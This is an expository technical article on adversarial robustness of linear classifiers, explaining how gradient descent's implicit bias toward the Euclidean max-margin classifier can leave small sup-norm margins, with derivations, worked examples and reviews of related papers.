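# Gradient descent's bias toward the Euclidean maximum margin and vulnerability to sup-norm perturbations

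## Linear classifiers, perturbation norms and margins

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. The alteration can be so small that a person comparing the two versions of an image sees no difference. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since studied why it occurs and how large an alteration a given classifier can withstand.

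How large a change to its input a classifier can withstand depends on how the change is measured and on which classifier training produced. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error on the training examples fastest. Even when many classifiers fit those examples equally well, gradient descent approaches a particular one. For linear models, this is the classifier whose boundary between the two classes is as far as possible from the training examples in Euclidean distance. Attacks on image classifiers often limit the change to any single pixel value instead, and a boundary that is far away in Euclidean distance can be close under this measure. For linear classifiers, both distances have exact formulas.

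### Outputs, labels and losses

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes

f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The signed output is y f(x), where y is the true label, and it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which is a line when d = 2 and a hyperplane when d is larger.

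Theoretical work often omits the offset b. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, mention that this can be done by appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input, which makes b one more weight, or by subtracting the mean from the data beforehand. The first method changes the problem slightly, because b then counts toward the size of the weights even though an attacker can't change the added coordinate.

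A training set is separable if some linear classifier labels all of it correctly, that is, if some w and b make every signed output positive. A separable set always has more than one such classifier, because a small enough change to w leaves every signed output positive.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier is doing. The exponential loss of an example is exp(−y f(x)), and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Both decrease toward zero as the signed output y f(x) grows, and they are nearly equal when it is large. At a signed output of 1, the exponential loss is 0.37 and the logistic loss is 0.31; at 10, both are about 0.00005.

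On separable data neither loss has a minimum at any finite w. If a classifier gets every example right, multiplying w and b by ten lowers the loss without changing the boundary or any prediction. The loss can therefore be brought arbitrarily close to zero along every separating direction, so a low loss alone does not determine where the boundary ends up. That depends on the training procedure, and gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin.

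### Three measures of size

The perturbation δ is the list of changes that an attacker adds to x. The L1 norm ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. The L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary length. The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞, or sup norm, is the largest absolute change. An attack of size ε in one of these norms may use any δ whose norm is at most ε.

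Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. This gives 3,072 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Faghri and colleagues attack such images with a sup-norm bound of 8/255, which lets the attacker change every value, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. People perceive the resulting pattern as random noise.

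An L1 bound instead limits the total absolute change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. A bound of 3 is enough to turn one black pixel white and leave the rest of the photograph alone. The sup-norm attack above has an L1 norm of about 96 if it changes every value by the maximum allowed.

An L2 perturbation can be spread over many pixels or concentrated in a few, and the resulting images can look very different. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, illustrate this with artificial grey images of 19 by 19 cells in which only the centre cell carries information about the class. An L2 perturbation of 5.7 spread at random over the 361 cells changes each by about 0.3, and the altered image is hard to tell from the original. But the class averages for the centre cell are 8 apart, so putting most of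 the perturbation there pushes a typical image past the midpoint, and a person would also assign it to the other class. A small norm is therefore only a rough guide to whether a person would notice the change, and Faghri and colleagues cite work arguing that none of these norms matches human perception.

### The worst perturbation

Suppose the attacker adds δ to x. The signed output becomes

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

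Only the last term depends on the attack, and it is a sum of d separate pieces, y w_j δ_j. A sup-norm bound restricts each δ_j on its own, so the attacker can make each piece as negative as possible without giving up anything elsewhere. The lowest value of piece j is −ε times the absolute value of w_j, and the attacker reaches it with δ_j = −ε y sign(w_j). Adding up the pieces gives

lowest signed output = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁.

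The worst sup-norm perturbation moves every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, and lowers the signed output by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Faghri and colleagues credit this observation to Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who stated it in terms of the sign of the gradient. For a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector w.

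The perturbation does not depend on x, so the same pattern does equal damage to every input with label +1, and its negative does equal damage to every input with label −1. The damage also adds up over coordinates. If all 3,072 weights of a classifier for CIFAR-10 images have absolute value 0.01, changing one colour value by 8/255 shifts the output by 0.0003, while changing all of them by that amount, with the right signs, shifts it by 0.96.

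Because the worst case has a formula, we can write it directly into the loss. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) does this for adversarial training, which fits the model to the worst allowed version of each example. For a linear classifier without offset, the exponential loss under a sup-norm attack becomes exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁), so training no longer requires a search over perturbations.

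For the other two norms, only the last step changes. Under an L2 bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≥ −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points opposite to w. The worst perturbation of an input with label +1 is therefore a step of length ε in the direction −w, which lowers the output by ε‖w‖₂. Shi and Ding use this to decide whether an input has any L2 adversarial example of size ε by testing only two perturbations, one step along w and one against it. Under an L1 bound, a perturbation of a given size has the most effect on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the attacker changes only that coordinate, and the output drops by ε‖w‖∞.

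The general statement uses the dual norm. For any norm ‖·‖ on perturbations, the dual norm of the weights is

‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm ‖w‖* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the output, so an attack of size ε moves it by up to ε‖w‖*. The L1 and L-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. More generally, Lp and Lq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

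### Three margins

A correct prediction at x stays correct under every attack of size ε as long as y(w·x + b) is larger than ε‖w‖*. The ratio y(w·x + b)/‖w‖* is therefore the distance from x to the decision boundary in the norm of the attack. A classifier's margin is the smallest such distance over the training points, so it depends on the attack norm.

| Limit on the attack | Worst change to an input with label +1 | Drop in output | Margin: smallest signed output divided by |
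| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sup norm (L-infinity) | every coordinate by ε, against the sign of its weight | ε‖w‖₁ | ‖w‖₁ (sup-norm margin) |
| L2 | a step of length ε against w | ε‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₂ (Euclidean margin) |
| L1 | one coordinate by ε, the one with the largest absolute weight | ε‖w‖∞ | ‖w‖∞ (L1-attack margin) |

Multiplying w and b by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the margin depends only on where the boundary lies.

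Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, point out that a training set stays linearly separable under every allowed perturbation if the attack is smaller than the largest margin any linear classifier attains on the original data. If the attack is larger, some choice of allowed perturbations leaves a set that no linear classifier separates.

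### Most robust, widest margin, smallest norm

Faghri and colleagues take from the book *Robust Optimization* (2009), by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski, a result that links three ways of choosing a linear classifier. Fix a norm for the attack and take separable data. The following problems then have the same solutions, up to the scale of w and b:

- find the classifier that keeps every training point correct under attacks of the largest possible size ε;
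- among weights with ‖w‖* ≤ 1, make the smallest signed output as large as possible;
- among classifiers whose signed outputs are all at least 1, make ‖w‖* as small as possible.

The proof starts from the most robust classifier. A point stays correct under every allowed δ if it stays correct under the worst one, so the requirement becomes y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖*. Separability ensures that w is not zero, so we can divide by ‖w‖*. The problem is then to maximize the smallest signed output over weights of dual norm 1, which is the maximum-margin problem. The strict inequality becomes "at least" because an attack exactly the size of the margin can move the nearest point onto the boundary. For the third problem, we rescale w and b so that the smallest signed output equals 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖*, so the widest margin corresponds to the smallest dual norm.

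The minimum-norm problem is convenient to solve because it involves neither δ nor ε, and Faghri and colleagues solve it for small data sets with standard convex-optimization software. Adversarial training needs a value of ε in advance, and if ε is too large, training can do no better than predicting the more frequent label for every input. The equivalence also turns any theorem about which norm of the weights a training method makes small into a theorem about which attacks the trained classifier resists best, at least on its training points.

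The proof relies on linearity to split f(x + δ) into f(x) and a term that depends only on δ, and f(x + δ) does not split this way for a nonlinear model. Faghri and colleagues obtain a version of the result for models that are exactly linear in a neighbourhood of each training point, where the size of the gradient at that point replaces ‖w‖*.

The L2 maximum-margin classifier is unique, but several classifiers can tie for the largest sup-norm margin. For example, if (1, 1) is labelled +1 and (−1, −1) is labelled −1, all non-negative weights that add up to 1 have the same sup-norm margin.

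### What "L1 margin" means

The equivalence involves two norms, one for the attack and one for the weights, and authors disagree about which should name the margin. The classifier often called "max L1-margin" maximizes the smallest signed output subject to the weights having L1 norm at most 1. According to the table above, it has the largest L-infinity distance to its training points, so it is the best linear defence against sup-norm attacks. The name can be misread as meaning robustness to attacks of small L1 norm.

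Tsilivis and colleagues name the margin after the norm that measures distance, so their L-infinity margin of a data set is the largest value, over all w, of the smallest signed output divided by ‖w‖₁. Li and colleagues follow the same convention. In at least one proof, Faghri and colleagues instead name it after the norm of the weights, so a maximum-margin classifier "with respect to" a norm is the one most robust to attacks in the dual of that norm. In a remark on the equivalence, they divide by ‖w‖ where their own proof calls for ‖w‖*. The safest way to identify a paper's convention is to check which norm of w is in the denominator.

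The L2 and L1 max-margin classifiers are named here for the norm of their weights. Among separating classifiers whose signed outputs are all at least 1, they have the smallest L2 and L1 weight norms, respectively. The L1 max-margin classifier therefore has the largest sup-norm margin. "Sup-norm margin", "Euclidean margin" and "L1-attack margin" always refer to distances.

### Two points in the plane

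Li and colleagues give an example with two training points, (10, 1) with label +1 and (−10, −1) with label −1. Because the points are symmetric about the origin, we can set b = 0 without loss. Multiplying each point by its label gives (10, 1) both times, so both signed outputs equal 10w₁ + w₂.

The Euclidean margin is the signed output 10w₁ + w₂ divided by the L2 norm of w. It is largest when w points in the same direction as the data point, as with w = (10, 1). The output is then 101, the norm is √101, and the margin is √101, about 10.05. The sup-norm margin is the same output divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Since 10w₁ + w₂ never exceeds ten times that sum, this margin is at most 10, and only weights (w₁, 0) with positive w₁ reach it. The L1 max-margin classifier therefore ignores the second coordinate, and its boundary is the vertical axis.

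The L2 solution has a sup-norm margin of 101/11, about 9.18. An attacker who subtracts 9.18 from both coordinates of (10, 1) moves it to (0.82, −8.18), on the L2 solution's boundary. Under attacks of size ε = 9.5, the L2 solution misclassifies both training points, while the L1 solution still classifies both correctly. The following table adds the remaining values and the classifier that best resists L1 attacks.

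| Weights | Euclidean margin | Sup-norm margin | L1-attack margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 1), the L2 max-margin classifier | 10.05 | 9.18 | 10.1 |
| (1, 0), the L1 max-margin classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 1), smallest L-infinity norm | 7.78 | 5.5 | 11 |

Each classifier is the best in just one column. Moving from the L2 to the L1 solution reduces the Euclidean margin by only half a percent, while moving from the L1 to the L2 solution reduces the sup-norm margin by eight percent.

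The second coordinate accounts for the difference. Changing the weights from (10, 0) to (10, 1) raises the signed output from 100 to 101, or one percent. The L2 norm grows by only half a percent, because a small weight adds very little to a sum of squares, so the Euclidean margin grows. The L1 norm grows by ten percent, from 10 to 11, so the sup-norm margin shrinks. Maximizing the Euclidean margin therefore puts a little weight on a weak coordinate, while maximizing the sup-norm margin puts none on it. The loss of sup-norm margin can be far larger than eight percent when the data have many weak coordinates.

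## Why gradient descent approaches the L2 max-margin classifier

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the L2 max-margin classifier, although the loss contains neither a margin nor a penalty on the size of the weights. They also explained why the margin is maximized in the L2 norm and why convergence is extremely slow.

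### The theorem

Consider a classifier without offset, and multiply each training input by its label to get z_n = y_n x_n. The signed output at training point n is then w·z_n. Gradient descent with step size η repeats the update

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)),

where L is the sum of the losses over the training points. The theorem has three conditions:

- The data are separable.
- The loss is smooth, decreases toward zero, and has an exponential tail: at a large signed output u, its slope is close to −exp(−u), up to constants. The logistic loss meets this condition. The exponential loss is not smooth everywhere, but the result holds for it too if the step size is small relative to the initial loss.
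- The step size is less than 2/(βσ²). Here β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change (it is 1/4 for the logistic loss), and σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. With such a step size, each update lowers the loss.

The starting weights can be anything. Under these conditions

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the L2 max-margin classifier, scaled so that its smallest signed output is 1. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost every data set it stays bounded. Since log t outgrows both, w(t) divided by its own length converges to ŵ divided by its length.

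The starting point does not affect the direction the weights approach, because they grow without limit. By contrast, in least-squares fitting of a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent converges to a finite solution, which has the smallest L2 norm only if training starts from zero or another suitable point.

### From the gradient to the support vectors

The argument is simplest for the exponential loss, where the negative gradient is

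−∇L(w) = Σ exp(−w·z_n) z_n.

Each update therefore adds a weighted sum of the labelled training points to w, with larger weights on the points that have smaller signed outputs.

The gradient is never zero, because the inner product of the negative gradient with any separating vector u is the sum of exp(−w·z_n) times u·z_n, and every term is positive. But gradient descent on a smooth loss, with a small enough step size, drives the gradient toward zero. This requires every exponential factor to shrink to zero, so every signed output w·z_n, and therefore the length of w, grows without bound.

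Suppose the weights settle into a direction v, so that w ≈ gv with g growing. Let the closest training points have v·z_n = 1 and some other point have v·z_n = 1.5. Their factors in the gradient are exp(−g) and exp(−1.5g). At g = 10 the closest points weigh about 150 times as much as the other point, and at g = 20 about 22,000 times as much. Eventually the closest points, the support vectors, almost entirely determine the updates.

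The weights are the sum of the starting point and all updates so far. As they grow, the starting point and the early updates become negligible, and the direction of w becomes a combination of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. After rescaling,

ŵ = Σ α_n z_n, with α_n ≥ 0, ŵ·z_n ≥ 1 for every n, and α_n = 0 wherever ŵ·z_n > 1.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order optimality conditions, for minimizing the L2 norm of the weights subject to signed outputs of at least 1. For this problem they guarantee that ŵ is optimal. The squared length of ŵ is Σ α_n ŵ·z_n, which equals Σ α_n because α_n is nonzero only where ŵ·z_n = 1. Let u be any other vector with u·z_n ≥ 1 for all n. Then ŵ·u = Σ α_n z_n·u is at least Σ α_n, the squared length of ŵ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u can't be shorter than ŵ.

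This sketch assumes that the direction has a limit, but the full proof by Soudry and colleagues does not. They substitute w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t) into the update rule and show that the growth of the first term, about ŵ/t per step, cancels the main part of the gradient step. Except on degenerate data sets, the remainder is small enough that its sum over all steps is finite.

Gradient descent favors the L2 norm because it changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Coordinate descent uses the same gradient but changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry in absolute value. With small steps on the exponential loss, it converges to the L1 max-margin classifier, which best resists sup-norm attacks. Soudry and colleagues point out that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost is a form of coordinate descent.

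The exponential tail is just as necessary. If the slope of the loss fell like 1/u³ instead, a point with signed output 1.5g would always have about 30 percent of the influence of a point with signed output g, however large g became, so distant points would keep influencing the boundary. According to Soudry and colleagues, their follow-up paper *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the L2 max-margin classifier.

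### How long the direction takes

When w is close to gŵ, the support vectors have signed output g and the gradient has size proportional to exp(−g). So g grows at a rate proportional to exp(−g), which makes exp(g) proportional to t and g close to log t. The loss is then of order 1/t, but the direction of w differs from its limit by about the remainder ρ(t) divided by log t.

Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost every separable data set, the distance between the normalized weights and their limit shrinks like 1/log t, as does the gap between the current Euclidean margin and the largest possible one. They also construct an example showing that these rates can't be improved in general, except possibly for a log log t factor on exceptional data sets.

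To illustrate the rate, suppose a data set has nine copies of the input (1, 0) with label +1 and one input (0, −1) with label −1. Multiplying each input by its label gives nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). The L2 max-margin direction is (1, 1), with a Euclidean margin of 0.707. If gradient descent starts from zero and minimizes the average logistic loss with step size 1, the two weights evolve separately. After a large number of steps t, the first is close to log(0.9t) and the second to log(0.1t).

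| Steps | Weights | Angle to the L2 max-margin direction | Euclidean margin | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | (6.8, 4.6) | 11° | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| 1 million | (13.7, 11.5) | 5.0° | 0.64 | 0.000002 |
| 1 trillion | (27.5, 25.3) | 2.4° | 0.68 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The gap between the two weights stays at log 9, about 2.2, because the first point occurs nine times as often. Its effect on the classifier's direction shrinks only because both weights grow. Halving the angle requires roughly squaring the number of steps, and reaching an angle of 1° would take about 10²⁸ steps.

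The effect of a poor starting point can persist in the same way. With the two training points (10, 1) and (−10, −1) from the earlier example, every gradient is a multiple of (10, 1), so gradient descent from zero points in the L2 max-margin direction after one step. If the starting weights instead have length 1 and are perpendicular to (10, 1), the updates never change that perpendicular component. With the exponential loss and a step size of 1/202, the weights after a million steps can be about (1.27, 1.13), still 36° from (10, 1). Their sup-norm margin is 5.8, compared with 9.18 for the L2 max-margin classifier. With a starting length of 0.1, the angle after a million steps is only about 4°.

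Dividing each gradient by its size speeds up convergence to the max-margin direction, because the steps no longer shrink along with the loss. Soudry and colleagues report that follow-up work achieved a rate of log t/√t this way for the exponential loss. At a million steps, log t/√t is 0.014, compared with 0.07 for 1/log t. For plain gradient descent, the size of the training set also matters, since log t grows so slowly that even a modest constant can dominate. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* notes that Soudry and colleagues left this dependence unspecified, and proves a tight rate for the exponential loss.

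The slow change in direction may help explain why classifiers can improve long after they fit their training data. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theorem predicts such a rise for a linear classifier, because the loss on any point that the limiting classifier gets wrong grows like log t as the weights grow. The results are consistent with a slowly growing margin, but the network is not linear and the experiment didn't measure its margin.

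### Large step sizes

Neural networks usually train with step sizes so large that the loss goes up and down from step to step, which the theorem's third condition rules out. For logistic regression, later work has removed most of this restriction. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved that if the data are non-degenerate, then with any constant step size the weights grow without bound along the max-margin direction, while the part perpendicular to it converges to a fixed vector. With the exponential loss, however, large steps can make the iterates diverge, because the loss has unbounded slope on misclassified points.

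Large steps also reduce the loss faster. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (2024) shows that the loss oscillates for a number of steps that is at most a multiple of η, then decreases at every step. After the oscillation ends, the loss falls roughly like 1/(ηt), so choosing η proportional to T gives a loss of about 1/T² after T steps, compared with about 1/T without large steps.

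The oscillating phase is much shorter than this bound. Crawshaw and Liu, in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026), proved that for two-dimensional data its length has a limit that doesn't depend on η, and conjectured the same in every dimension. Wen, Wen and Teng, in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026), disproved the conjecture. For n training points in d dimensions, with n fixed and a small enough margin, the worst-case length grows like (log η)^(min(n, d) − 2). Gong and Li, in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026), independently proved a bound that is also a power of log η, with an exponent that depends on the margin and the rank of the data. Gradient descent can also be fast without oscillating. *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for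 Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) uses a preset schedule of growing steps that avoids this phase and reaches a low loss far sooner than the 1/t rate would allow.

These speed-ups are all in reducing the loss, and a classifier can have a tiny loss while pointing far from the L2 max-margin direction. Gong and Li show that if all inputs have length at most 1 and the largest Euclidean margin is at least 1/√2, a single step from zero with η ≥ 64n² brings the loss below 1/η. The ten-point data set above meets these conditions, with η = 6,400. The first step moves the weights to (2880, 320), which is η/2 times the average labelled point. The loss is then about 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but the Euclidean margin is 0.11, less than a sixth of the maximum. To reach the direction (1, 1), the second weight would have to grow to about 2,880, which would take more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ steps because it grows logarithmically.

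Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study adversarial training of a logistic model under sup-norm attacks of size c, where c = 0 is ordinary training. They show that for any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges at the rate log log t/log t, and they give a data set with c = 1/4 on which it converges no faster. For positive c, the limit is the L2 max-margin classifier of an enlarged data set that contains every allowed perturbation of every point, which differs from the limit of ordinary training.

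### Stopping early

In practice training ends after thousands or millions of steps, so the classifier at that point is the one that matters. Stopping early can even be preferable. By standard bounds, a classifier with a large margin tends to do well on new inputs, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses these bounds to explain why the classifiers that gradient descent finds generalize. This explanation works best when the labels have little noise.

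*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines the noisy case. The inputs are Gaussian and each label is drawn at random from a true logistic model, so even the best possible classifier is wrong a constant fraction of the time. The training set is still separable because the data have at least as many dimensions as training points, and gradient descent run to its limit fits every label, including those that contradict the true model.

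As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident in its mistakes, and its expected logistic loss on new inputs becomes infinite. If training stops at the right time, the expected loss instead approaches the best possible value as the number of examples increases. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping also gets close to the best error rate with a number of examples polynomial in the desired accuracy, while any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many. The right stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the result assumes a perfectly tuned stopping time.

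Stopping early does not remove the preference for a small L2 norm. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compare the weights along the path of gradient descent with those that minimize the loss plus an L2 penalty, at matching penalty strengths. The ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45°. With a penalty the minimizer is finite, and *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that large steps speed up training in this case as well. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of the minimizer approaches the L2 max-margin classifier, a result that Soudry and colleagues credit to Rosset and co-workers. However, weights whose directions are within 45° of each other can have very different sup-norm margins. In the two-point example, the L2 solution (10, 1) is 39° from the weights (1, 1), whose sup-norm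 margin is far smaller.

### Mini-batches

Computing the full gradient on a large data set is slow, so each update normally uses a random subset of the training points, called a mini-batch. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) cites earlier proofs that gradient descent with mini-batches still converges to the L2 max-margin direction if the step size is small enough, with or without momentum. Momentum means that each update uses a running average of recent gradients.

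Li, Tang and Zou study normalized steepest descent, which moves a set distance at each step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest under a chosen norm. The L2 version divides the gradient by its length, and the sup-norm version keeps only the sign of each entry. Without momentum, they can guarantee even correct classification of the training data only when every update uses the full data set, and they construct an example in which smaller batches fail.

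Normalization causes the problem by rescaling every batch gradient to the same length, so points far from the boundary move the weights as much as points near it. In plain gradient descent, a batch of points far from the boundary has a tiny gradient and barely moves the weights, which lets the support vectors dominate. In the ten-point example with batches of size one, every pass through the data adds nine steps along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1), whatever the current weights are. With slowly decreasing step sizes, the direction of the weights tends to (9, 1), which has a Euclidean margin of 0.11, while the full-batch method tends to (1, 1).

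Momentum reduces the effect because it averages gradients from several batches before rescaling them. Li, Tang and Zou prove that the margin then comes close to the largest possible margin, and that the remaining gap vanishes as the batches get larger or the average covers more steps. A correction called variance reduction combines each batch gradient with a full gradient computed once per pass. It restores the full-batch limit for any batch size, but convergence is slower. All these guarantees assume a decreasing step size.

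### Adam and Muon

Many large models train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, or with Muon, which makes all the singular values of each weight matrix's update equal. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) shows that Adam favours a large margin relative to the L-infinity norm of the weights, and Muon a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm (largest singular value) among the weight matrices. These results extend earlier ones for linear classifiers and assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the step size decays suitably. For a linear classifier with a single weight vector, the spectral norm is the L2 norm, so Muon favours the same classifier as gradient descent. The result for Adam leaves out the small constant added to the denominator to avoid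 division by zero. With the constant, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the constant outweighs the shrinking gradients, but in practice it is usually negligible throughout training. In an earlier two-dimensional experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam's classifier had not reached the L2 max-margin solution after two million epochs. For a linear classifier, Adam favours a large L1-attack margin, not a large sup-norm margin. In the two-point example, Adam without the constant, started from zero, changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so it ends up in the direction (1, 1), with a sup-norm margin of 5.5 against 9.18 for gradient descent.

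## How much margin the L2 solution can lose in other norms

In the two-point example, the sup-norm margin of the L2 max-margin classifier was eight percent below the largest that any linear classifier achieves on the same data. The loss can be much larger when inputs have more coordinates. For separable data with d coordinates, the margin ratio (the sup-norm margin of the L2 solution divided by the largest sup-norm margin of any linear classifier) is at least 2/(1 + √d), and it equals this bound for some data sets. The bound is 0.83 for d = 2, but only 0.069 for the 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 image.

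The bound on the margin ratio follows from a geometric fact about the L2 solution and an inequality between norms. Published papers prove both but don't state the bound, so the full derivation is below.

### The L2 solution as a shortest vector

For a classifier without offset, let z_n again be the training input x_n multiplied by its label. The convex hull of these labelled points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

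The KKT conditions express the L2 solution ŵ as a sum of labelled points with nonnegative coefficients α_n, and these coefficients add up to the squared length of ŵ. Dividing ŵ by its squared length therefore gives a weighted average of the labelled points,

p = ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂².

This p is the shortest vector in the convex hull. Every labelled point satisfies ŵ·z_n ≥ 1, so every weighted average h of them also satisfies ŵ·h ≥ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, h has length at least 1/‖ŵ‖₂, which is both the length of p and the largest Euclidean margin on the data.

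*Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) uses the same sum of coefficients to bound how often the L2 max-margin classifier errs on new inputs. *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration* (Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky, 2021) uses the shortest vector, p, to describe training. With the exponential loss, the negative gradient divided by the loss is a weighted average of the labelled points, so each gradient descent update moves the weights in the direction of some point in the hull. These averages approach p as training continues. Ji and colleagues speed up this convergence with a form of momentum, which shrinks the gap to the largest Euclidean margin roughly like 1/t² instead of 1/log t. The faster method has the same limit, so it ends with the same sup-norm margin.

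### From the hull to the bound

Since p is a rescaled copy of ŵ, it defines the same boundary. Its signed output is ‖p‖₂² at the support vectors and at least that much at every other training point. The sup-norm margin of the L2 solution is therefore

‖p‖₂²/‖p‖₁.

Now let w be any other classifier. Its smallest signed output can't exceed a weighted average of its signed outputs. If we use the weights that produce p, this average is w·p, which is at most ‖w‖₁‖p‖∞. Dividing by ‖w‖₁ shows that no linear classifier has a sup-norm margin above ‖p‖∞. Combining the two results gives

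margin ratio ≥ ‖p‖₂² / (‖p‖₁‖p‖∞).

The same argument works for attacks with a bounded L1 norm. The L2 solution then has margin ‖p‖₂²/‖p‖∞, and no classifier has a margin above ‖p‖₁. The ratio of these two is the same as for sup-norm attacks, so the same bound limits the loss of margin.

It remains to find how large ‖p‖₁‖p‖∞ can be compared with ‖p‖₂². The L1 norm is at most √d times the L2 norm, and the L-infinity norm is at most the L2 norm, so the product is at most √d‖p‖₂². This estimate is too pessimistic, because the first inequality is tight only when all coordinates have the same absolute value, and the second only when a single coordinate is nonzero. Lara Benitez (2026), in *A Sharp Norm Inequality and Buzano's Inequality via Determinants*, proves the best possible version:

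‖p‖₁‖p‖∞ ≤ ((1 + √d)/2) ‖p‖₂².

The paper's proof computes the determinants of a family of matrices, but completing the square also works. Let a be the largest absolute value in p, let u_j be the other absolute values, and let C be a positive constant. Since (√C u_j − a/(2√C))² is never negative,

a u_j ≤ C u_j² + a²/(4C).

Adding these inequalities over the d − 1 smaller coordinates, and then adding a² to both sides, gives

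a(a + Σ u_j) ≤ C Σ u_j² + a²(1 + (d − 1)/(4C)).

The left side is ‖p‖₁‖p‖∞. The right side equals C‖p‖₂² if 1 + (d − 1)/(4C) = C, whose positive solution is C = (1 + √d)/2. Both sides are equal only if every u_j is a/(2C) = a/(1 + √d).

This completes the proof that the margin ratio is at least 2/(1 + √d). The proof also covers classifiers with an offset b, as long as the L2 solution minimizes the norm of w alone. The coefficients of the two classes then have equal sums, so b drops out of the weighted average. If training treats b as another weight, gradient descent makes the joint norm of w and b small, and the proof no longer applies.

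### One data point that attains the bound

Consider a training set with the input z labelled +1 and the input −z labelled −1, where

z = (1, t, t, …, t) and t = 1/(1 + √d).

Both inputs give the same labelled point z, so the hull contains only z and the L2 solution points along z. The largest possible sup-norm margin is ‖z‖∞ = 1, attained by the classifier that uses only the first coordinate. The margin ratio is therefore exactly ‖z‖₂²/(‖z‖₁‖z‖∞). Since ‖z‖₁ = √d and ‖z‖₂² = 2√d/(1 + √d), the ratio is 2/(1 + √d).

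| Coordinates | Example of such an input | Smallest possible margin ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 784 | 28 × 28 grey image | 0.069 |
| 3,072 | 32 × 32 colour image | 0.035 |
| 150,528 | 224 × 224 colour image | 0.005 |

For d = 784, the first coordinate of z is 1 and each of the other 783 is 1/29, or 0.034. The L2 solution has a signed output of 1.93 on this point, and just over half of that comes from the first coordinate. However, the weak coordinates account for 27/28 of the L1 norm of the weights, which determines how much a sup-norm attack can lower the output. An attack of size 2/29 (0.069) lowers the first coordinate to 27/29 and changes every weak coordinate from 1/29 to −1/29. The first coordinate then contributes 27/29 to the output and the weak coordinates together contribute −27/29, so the point lies on the boundary.

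The following table compares the L2 solution with the best classifiers for the two other attack norms.

| Weights (d = 784) | Euclidean margin | Sup-norm margin | L1-attack margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z, the L2 max-margin classifier | 1.39 | 0.069 | 1.93 |
| (1, 0, …, 0), the L1 max-margin classifier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, …, 1), smallest L-infinity norm | 1 | 0.036 | 28 |

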